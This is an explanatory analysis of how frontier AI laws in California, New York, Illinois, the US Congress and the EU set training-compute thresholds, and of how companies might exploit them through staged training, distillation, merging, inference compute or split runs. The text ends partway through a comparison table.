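# Lookback clauses and loophole-closing tests in frontier AI thresholds

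## What the thresholds are and what crossing them does

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, apply only to developers above a threshold. Most of these laws set the threshold as an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. A developer above the threshold must publish reports and notify a government office of serious incidents. A large enough developer must also write and follow a safety plan.

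The duties apply only to companies that cross a threshold, so the threshold's wording determines who has them. A company may cross it once and never again. It may buy a finished model instead of training one, or keep its training runs in one affiliate and its revenue in another. Drafters address such cases with lookback clauses, which make present status depend on past conduct or figures, and anti-avoidance clauses, which disregard an arrangement because of its purpose or lack of substance.

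### Measuring a training run

The unit is the FLOP: one integer or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, a short formula comes close to the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, adding another 4. Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it remains the usual first estimate.

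A dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens works out at 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold of 10^26 in the American texts. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model comes to 9.6 × 10^25, which is under it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, works out at 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the American one.

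A developer can also calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. For example, 25,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of peak, would take about 116 days (10 million seconds) to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $139 million.

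A model's total parameter count can be misleading, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token and the formula counts only those. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would need 170 trillion tokens to reach the total in the first example.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer decides the size of the model and the amount of data before a run starts, or at least the number of chips and how many weeks they will run, so it can work out its legal position before the model exists. California's SB 53, the first of the state frontier laws to take effect, depends on this. Its definition of a frontier developer, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, includes a person who has only begun training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A test of the model's behaviour could not identify such a person, because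 there is no model to test yet.

The other reason is that compute correlates with capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and models that predict text better have generally been better at the tasks people care about. The relation is loose for any single model. It also changes over time, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a rising level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, an eighth as much.

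The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires the Commerce Department official who reviews the thresholds to take advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency into account.

### Model, developer and tier

A threshold can attach to a model, to a developer or to a heavier tier of developer, and SB 53 has all three.

Under that law, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks, so a weather model could exceed 10^26 operations and still not qualify. The threshold also applies to each model separately. A developer that has trained a frontier model and later releases a small model far below the threshold does not have to produce a frontier report on the small model.

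A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report covering such things as intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It also may not punish safety staff covered by the Act for raising such risks.

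A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. (An affiliate is a person that controls, is controlled by, or shares common control with another.) The revenue test brings in the costly duties:

- to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a documented plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to review it every year;
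- to add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to each transparency report;
- to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- to run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns.

Only this tier is subject to the Act's civil penalties for breaching the publishing and reporting duties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A small frontier developer in California therefore has obligations but faces little financial penalty for breaching them.

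The FRONTIER Act keeps this structure and adds a higher tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Every frontier developer would also face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A large frontier developer would also need a framework, a yearly outside audit of its compliance with it, and a current registration with the Commerce Department. A very large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would report on the adequacy of its safeguards at least every six months.

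The two texts use different tier tests, so the same developer can be in the light tier under one and the large tier under the other. Suppose a start-up trains the model of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP described above, earned $80 million last year and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years. It crosses the same compute threshold under both texts. In California it is a frontier developer in the light tier. Under the federal bill it would be in the large tier, which begins at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months.

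The federal bill's definitions contain no capability test, though press accounts are sometimes unclear about this. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) is closer to the text in describing requirements tiered by the size of the developer.

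### The main texts and where they stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy in October 2023, and later drafters largely copied it. Utah's HB 286 paired 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue tier before it failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and has a different effect. A general-purpose model that passes it is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer may contest that presumption.

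| Text | Compute line (FLOP) | Tier test | Legal status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Signed October 30, 2023 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26, with training costs above $100 million | None | Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Never took effect |
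| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | In force | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Law, not yet in force | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties for large developers | Law, by the account of one federal sponsor's office | Not confirmed |
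| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | Over 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Pending in the House | Framework duty one year after enactment |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None by revenue; the heavier tier is a class of model | In force | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |

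The New York date comes from Mondaq's April 2026 notice on the final RAISE Act. Saxena reported in September that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the federal bill's Democratic co-author, counted Illinois, along with California and New York, among the states whose frontier safety laws the bill would federalize.

The federal bill is the least settled entry in the table. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction to June, probably because the bill's sponsors released a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4.

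In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the bill could be combined with the others from the same draft in time for a floor vote in December. Whether the hearing took place is unconfirmed, and reports from late November describe a rewrite instead of a combined package. The midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that text was still unpublished on November 29. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Those changes include new disclosure and audit requirements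 for AI systems that help build their successors.

Until the new text appears, the July figures are the only federal ones to analyse, and they may be changed or dropped. The bill lapses when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has also circulated a competing draft bill that builds on its June 2026 framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework would cover developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The July FRONTIER Act requires a developer to pass both its revenue test and its spending test.

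One of Trahan's changes affects which thresholds apply. The July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so developers would mostly be tested against one federal definition. Under her November summary, more protective state laws would stand. A developer would then have to check itself against the federal threshold and each surviving state threshold, each with a different tier test.

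### Two errors and five questions

Any compute threshold will cover some developers whose models are harmless and miss some whose models are dangerous, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other. The FRONTIER Act's standard for updating the thresholds addresses both errors by saying that they should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. A threshold of 10^25 covers Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that newer systems have long since surpassed. A threshold of 10^26 misses any developer that gets dangerous ability from less compute, through either better algorithms or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

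Tiers reduce the burden of covering harmless models. A small developer that crosses the compute threshold with a harmless model bears only the light duties, so a legislature can set the threshold lower than it could if every duty applied there. Tiers don't help when the law fails to cover a dangerous model, and a revenue test can make that problem worse, since a company with no sales may still train one.

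Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which training compute the definition counts. Suppose a company trains the dense model on 16 trillion tokens, using 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and then uses another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold if reinforcement learning counts and stays under it otherwise.

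Suppose next that the company did only the reinforcement learning, on a model that another firm had built. Either firm, both or neither may be the frontier developer, depending on how the law decides who trained the model.

Three years later, the company has deleted the model and trains nothing larger than 10^24 operations. It still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date. Lookback clauses address how long that status should last.

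The company may also have put the training run in a subsidiary with no revenue while its parent earns billions. Its tier then depends on whose revenue the law counts along with its own.

Finally, lawmakers have to decide who may change the threshold as algorithms improve, and in which direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. The official could therefore exempt harmless developers from the law but could not extend it to a dangerous developer below the threshold.

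## Counting the compute that went into a model

The operations that count toward the threshold in California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, include those from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected dataset.

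The other American texts use nearly the same sentence. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation, that New York adopted California's language in its March 2026 amendments and that Illinois's SB 315 matches it. The federal FRONTIER Act replaces "material" with "substantial", which is a problem because the bill separately defines "substantial modification".

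### Adding up the stages

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model, the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from broad data. It then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses 10^26 on its own, but the counting rule adds them, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Dividing the work into ten stages of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP each would give the same total.

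Earlier texts did not clearly prevent this kind of splitting. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that Executive Order 14110 had no provision on fine-tuning, so it was unclear whether compute after the first 7 × 10^25 operations counted. On their reading, California's vetoed SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the threshold, so the same company would have escaped that bill too.

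The counting rule works as a lookback clause with no time limit, so the original run counts in full however old it is. If the company adds 1 × 10^25 of further training each year to its 7 × 10^25 model, the third update brings the total to exactly 10^26, which is not over the threshold, and the fourth takes it over.

It does not add compute across sibling models, though. Suppose the company makes five specialised versions of the 7 × 10^25 model and spends 1 × 10^25 on each. It has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP altogether, but each version's total is only 8 × 10^25, so none is a frontier model.

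The rule also has no minimum, so even a small amount of later training counts. Pistillo and Villalobos argued against counting all of it. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and one public repository held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one round or across several combined.

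The figure comes from a scaling law published in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Measurements of that error vary by about 1%, so a developer needs a drop of about 2% to be confident that the model has improved. That drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which was rounded up to give the figure.

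A 15% allowance is large for a model close to the threshold. In the earlier example of 9.6 × 10^25 plus 1 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the addition is 10.4%, so it would not count and the model would stay below 10^26, whereas under SB 53 the model crosses that threshold. The allowance also suits current development less well than it once did. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and that development has since relied heavily on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation.

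There is still a case for exempting some later training. A developer at 9.95 × 10^25 would cross the threshold if it used another 1 × 10^24 to teach its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends leaving out work undertaken only to reduce risks to society. The word "only" matters because the training that makes a model refuse some requests often makes it better at following others.

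### Fuller accounting rules

Under California's provision, compute used for a technique it does not name counts only if the technique falls under "other material modifications". Industry, regulators and researchers have each written more detailed rules.

In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally, regardless of their numerical precision. It also recommends leaving out several kinds of computation that it considers irrelevant to the finished model.

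The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU AI Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, although they do not bind developers. Under the guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

Casper and colleagues would start with all the compute a project uses, then subtract the compute spent on safety work and the compute used to produce resources that were already openly available. Developers could make reasonable estimates but would have to itemize them, so that a regulator could see what each total includes.

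| Compute spent on | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | No express rule | No express rule | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already open |
| Generating synthetic data | No express rule | No express rule | Counts, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | Counts |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | No express rule | Discarded versions do not count | Failed experiments do not count | Counts |
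| Training models that are later merged | Perhaps, as a material modification | Counts if joint training follows | Counts | Counts |
| Safety work | Counts if it is fine-tuning | No express rule | Safety testing does not count | Does not count if reducing risk is its only purpose |

Leaving recomputation out of the count is easy to defend because it doesn't make the model more capable. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recalculating them when needed. If a developer recalculates everything, training takes about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula takes 1.2 × 10^26 on the chips. The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation. SB 53 doesn't address it, so a developer that works from chip usage could get a total above the threshold while one that uses the formula gets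 a total below it for the same run.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of it goes to producing attempts, and the model may learn from only some of them. Producing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learns from one in every four attempts, all of equal length, producing them takes about 8 operations for every 6 used in learning.

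In the example of 7 × 10^25 plus 4 × 10^25, only about 1.7 × 10^25 of the reinforcement learning compute would then have gone into adjusting the model. A developer that counted only that part of the reinforcement learning would report a total of 8.7 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold. California's wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, supports counting the full amount, but the statute would be safer if it mentioned the attempts.

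Precision also matters when a model is close to the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 might actually be at 1.04 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%, which is also the Forum's figure. SB 53's definitions contain no margin.

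### An unreleased teacher and a released student

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and never releases it. The teacher then generates 50 trillion tokens of new text. The company keeps the best tenth, mixes it with other data, and trains a student with 200 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company releases the student.

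The teacher used another 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 10^26 FLOP to generate the new text, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The student's total depends on how much of this earlier compute the law counts.

| What the count includes | Student's total (FLOP) | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus writing the text that the company kept | 3 × 10^25 | No |
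| The same, plus writing the text that it discarded | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 4.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

California's text most naturally gives a total of 2 × 10^25, because the student has no earlier training run and the company has not modified an existing model. The Commission's method gives 1.2 × 10^26. Its guidelines include an example with the same proportion, in which a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission would leave out the teacher's training, but Casper and colleagues would count it too, for a total of 4.2 × 10^26.

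SB 53 still applies to the company in part. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, since the definition does not require a release, and if it is a large developer, its reports on internal use would cover the teacher. But the student isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report. The Act's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents also refer to frontier models. If thieves copied the student's parameters and used them to injure people, the Act would not require the company to report the theft.

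The result changes if the company builds the student out of the teacher, for example by deleting some of the teacher's parameters (pruning) and training the rest further. The teacher would then be the "preceding foundation model" in California's sentence, and its 3 × 10^26 FLOP would count toward the student's total. The teacher's compute would not count if the student started from random values and learned from the teacher's text, even if the two methods produced equally capable models.

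European law is less clear about distillation than the Commission's list of exceptions suggests. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pretraining run as one model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes from this that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled version's total. That is hard to reconcile with the express exclusion of compute used to train a teacher model.

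One way to reconcile the passages is to ask first whether the student is a new model. If it had a large pretraining run of its own, it is new, and the teacher's training compute does not count. If the provider only compressed the teacher, the student is the same model, and its total already includes the teacher's compute. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

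While SB 1047 was still pending, Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* described the European version of the scheme, in which a company keeps a teacher model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP off the EU market and sells a student model trained with less. Harned added that the scheme might fail because the AI Act also allows classification by capability. The American definitions have no capability-based alternative.

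Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to extend a compute threshold to students. A law could cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by the factor of compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to about ten. Either version covers the 2 × 10^25 student, since a tenfold reduction lowers a 10^26 threshold to 10^25.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, however. It comes partly from comparisons of model size and partly from experiments with small models, and the estimates vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. With that figure, the adjusted threshold would be 4 × 10^25, and the student would be below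 it.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature addressed the problem of distilled student models before it adopted California's wording. S6953-B, the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by applying knowledge distillation to a model that met the first definition, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

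At the earlier section's price of about $139 million for 10^26 operations, the teacher in the example would cost about $417 million and the student about $28 million. Both would have been frontier models. The $5 million minimum buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at that price, so the clause would have covered models well below the compute threshold but not hobbyist projects or most academic ones.

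The distillation clause had gaps. The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples, and required the student model to be smaller than the teacher with similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer could have avoided this definition by making the student the same size, or by using the teacher to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning. It could also have argued that the student was not quite as capable.

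The March 2026 amendments removed both the distillation branch and the $100 million cost minimum. Maldonado describes the change as a move to California's language, so uniformity between the states is the most likely reason. She gives no separate argument against covering distilled models, and she lists distillation among the ways developers can get high capability without a large training run. Under the amended wording, a model distilled from a frontier model no longer counts as a frontier model itself.

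There are good arguments against simply restoring the clause or counting every teacher's compute. A company might use one teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to train twenty students, including one small enough to run on a phone. If each student inherited the teacher's full total, the law would count the same training run twenty times and treat the phone model as a frontier model, although a model that small may lack most of the teacher's dangerous abilities. New York's cost minimum handled that case reasonably well.

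A company that buys access to a teacher model may also not know how much compute went into it, because the model's developer keeps the figure secret. Text on the public internet increasingly comes from AI models, and nobody can trace all of it. The Commission leaves out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data for roughly this reason. But a developer could exploit this exclusion by publishing its teacher's text shortly before training on it, which would remove 10^26 FLOP from the student's total. A drafter could close this loophole by counting the compute behind any synthetic data that the developer or its affiliates generated, whether or not they published it.

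### Merged models and discarded runs

Developers can also merge models by averaging or otherwise combining the parameters of several trained models to make one. Merging takes almost no compute. If the company with five specialised versions merged them, the Commission would count the training behind all the combined parameters, which is 7 × 10^25 for the shared original plus 5 × 10^25 for the five specialisations, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Under California's sentence, the company could describe the merged model as one version at 8 × 10^25 with a trivial later modification.

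A law that covers merging should count each operation only once. Adding the five versions' full totals would give 4 × 10^26 operations, because the compute for the shared original would be counted five times.

Language models can work together without being merged. Harned describes mixture of agents, a technique in which models see one another's answers before they reply. Researchers combined six openly available models this way and outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. The frontier laws apply their threshold to each model separately, so such a combination may be powerful without containing a frontier model.

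The Forum would count each component's compute separately unless the developer trains the components together. Its example is a chatbot with a separate safety filter. Adding the filter's compute to the chatbot's would give the developer a reason to leave the filter out.

Another technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this uses 20–76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Suppose a company expands a model trained with 1 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it with a further 6 × 10^25. The cumulative total is 7 × 10^25, but at a saving of 50% the result would match a model trained from scratch with 1.4 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. It isn't obvious why expansion should have its own lower threshold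 when other improvements in training methods do not. A power to change the threshold for all models would treat efficiency gains more evenly.

The treatment of discarded runs is more contentious. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model from scratch, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP for each and 2 × 10^26 in total, then releases the best and deletes the others. The Forum would count only 2 × 10^25, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from the discarded versions. But the company needed all ten to find the best one. The Commission counts discarded samples of synthetic data for the same reason, but its guidelines have no equivalent rule for discarded versions of a model.

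Counting everything would also cause practical problems. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments whose lessons feed into several later models, and there is no clear way to divide the compute among them. Assigning the full amount to each model would count it repeatedly. The Commission therefore leaves out experiments that contribute only lessons. A workable compromise would count full-scale versions trained as candidates for the same release and leave out smaller experiments. Casper and colleagues would go further, and their itemized reports would at least show regulators how much compute a developer had placed in the excluded categories.

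### Compute spent on answers

After training, a model also uses compute each time it answers a request, a process called inference. A developer can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. California's counting rule covers the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the compute it uses on each answer.

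Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute. Their baseline is the inference compute of a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion. Using 100 to 1,000 times that amount per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, but beyond that point performance on most tasks stops improving. In mathematics and coding, performance keeps improving, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much inference replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On these figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 if its operator used 1,000 times as much compute on each answer.

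They recommend adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. The calculation is sensitive, as their own worked example shows when it raises inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, a factor of 10,000, but treats the increase as a factor of 1,000. They warn that the exchange rate varies by task. Much of the evidence comes from repeated sampling by models that predate today's reasoning systems, so a legislature should not write these numbers into a statute.

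A threshold that included inference compute could turn a developer into a frontier developer because of what its customers did. Training compute is fixed once a version of a model is finished, but inference compute depends on how people use the model. The same model may answer one customer with little compute and run for hours for another. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone with enough chips can choose how much inference compute to use.

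Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that cost may limit the loophole, since a developer would have to pay for the extra compute on every request. This limit would matter less for rare, serious misuse than for a mass-market product. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the compute costs $10, which would not deter someone who needed only a few hundred such answers. Testing what a model can do with generous inference compute would address this risk better than counting more compute toward the training total, and would also help with distilled models.

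### A misplaced definition in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill's rule for counting compute has a fault that California's lacks. In the U.S. House of Representatives text dated July 22, 2026, the day before the bill was introduced, the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". However, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that requires a new catastrophic risk assessment. Its examples are enabling customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and adding a feature.

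That definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must publish a new transparency report, but it does not work for counting compute. Releasing a model's parameters may create serious risk but takes no training, while model expansion takes a great deal of training and need not change how the developer deploys the model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then expands it with another 4 × 10^25. In California, the expansion is fairly clearly a material modification, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the federal text, a regulator would have to call the expansion fine-tuning or rely on the word "includes", which suggests that the list of training that counts is not complete. Either argument might succeed, but the company would have grounds to contest it.

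The definition is also circular here. It covers changes to a frontier model, but the counting rule is used to decide whether a model is a frontier model. At 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the company's model isn't one yet, so no change the company makes to it can be a substantial modification as the bill defines the term.

The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are kinds of substantial modification, so a developer could also argue that they count only when they change how the developer deploys the model. This argument is weak because the bill explicitly names both, but a small change in drafting would rule it out.

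The drafters probably introduced the fault when they adapted California's sentence. The federal bill reserves "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework, so they needed another adjective and chose "substantial", which the bill also defines. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, but those criteria must stay within the statutory definition, so they could not turn a rule about deployment into one about training.

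A nearby error in the bill is more harmless. The bill numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so "subsection (t)" means definition 20. Readers can correct that by counting through the alphabet, but the counting rule needs new wording, such as "or any other further training of the model, including training after the developer adds or combines parameters". This would cover expansion and any training after a merger, but not the training of the other merged models or the compute behind a teacher model, which need separate clauses.

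## Deciding whose training it was

The counting rule's total for a model includes the original training run, no matter who carried it out. A law that puts duties on developers must also settle whose training it was. This is obvious when one company does all the training, but much less obvious with open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and train further.

A law can attribute training compute cumulatively or personally. Under a cumulative count, each person who trains a model is responsible for all the compute that went into it, including what others used earlier, so a hobbyist who slightly adjusts a huge model can look like its developer. Under a personal count, each person is responsible only for the compute they used, which lets two companies split a large run so that neither reaches the threshold.

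### The wording of the four American texts

California's definition, as Counsel Stack publishes it, requires that the person has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and that for this model the person "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The second condition suggests counting the computing power that the person used or intends to use, rather than everything that went into the model. The bill that rewrote the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the same condition in almost identical words.

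Illinois has no such condition. The final text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same phrase. Neither definition refers to the computing power a person has used.

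California's wording is the clearer of the two, but it leaves room for argument. It refers to technical specifications in a subdivision that contains both the 10^26 figure and the counting rule. A regulator could argue that the counting rule includes the original run, so that a modifier "has used" all the computing power that went into the model. The better reading counts only the computing power the modifier used itself, because a modifier did not use the chips that ran someone else's training two years earlier, and because under the regulator's reading the second condition would hardly narrow the first.

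The Illinois and federal phrase "using computing power" is ambiguous because it can describe either the person's own training or the model's whole history. On the first reading, only the computing power that person used counts, and the result is the same as California's. On the second, all the computing power ever used to train the model counts, and anyone who trains it further qualifies.

The stronger argument for the personal count is that a cumulative count would cover thousands of people who have made trivial changes to someone else's model, and nothing suggests that either legislature wanted that. A weaker argument is that courts try to give every phrase a meaning, and the phrase at issue would add nothing under a cumulative count, because a frontier model by definition was already trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a model whose training has only begun does not yet meet that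 definition, so the phrase may be there to identify runs that will be large enough to matter once they finish.

Apart from its effect on modifiers, dropping "intends to use" makes it less clear when a company becomes a frontier developer. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in California from the first day. In Illinois, it has initiated the training of a model that will become a frontier model, but it may not count as a frontier developer until the total passes 10^26.

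### A small modifier and a split run

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends 10^22 FLOP fine-tuning it. At the price used earlier, about $139 million for 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning costs about $14,000 and adds 0.005% to the model's total compute. The modified version is still a frontier model under all four texts because the original run counts.

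In California and New York, the firm is not a frontier developer on the better reading, because its own compute is one ten-thousandth of the threshold. In Illinois and under the federal bill, whether it is one depends on how a court reads the phrase about computing power. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, so its law does not cover many small modifiers on any reading.

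The Illinois ambiguity could be expensive for a large company that modifies a model. The state's revenue test counts all gross revenue, not just revenue from AI. A bank with $10 billion in annual revenue that did this fine-tuning would, on a cumulative count, be a large frontier developer. From 2028 it would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, even if only its own staff used the model. The federal bill would probably leave the bank in the light tier, because the large tier also requires $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months.

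Suppose that one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and an unaffiliated firm then trains it with another 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model everywhere. The first firm's model was below the 10^26 threshold. The second firm's training raised the total above it, but that firm used less than 10^26 FLOP itself.

| Text | Modifier who adds 10^22 to a 2 × 10^26 model | First firm, 9 × 10^25 | Second firm, 9 × 10^25 |
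|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Probably not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Probably not | No | Probably not |
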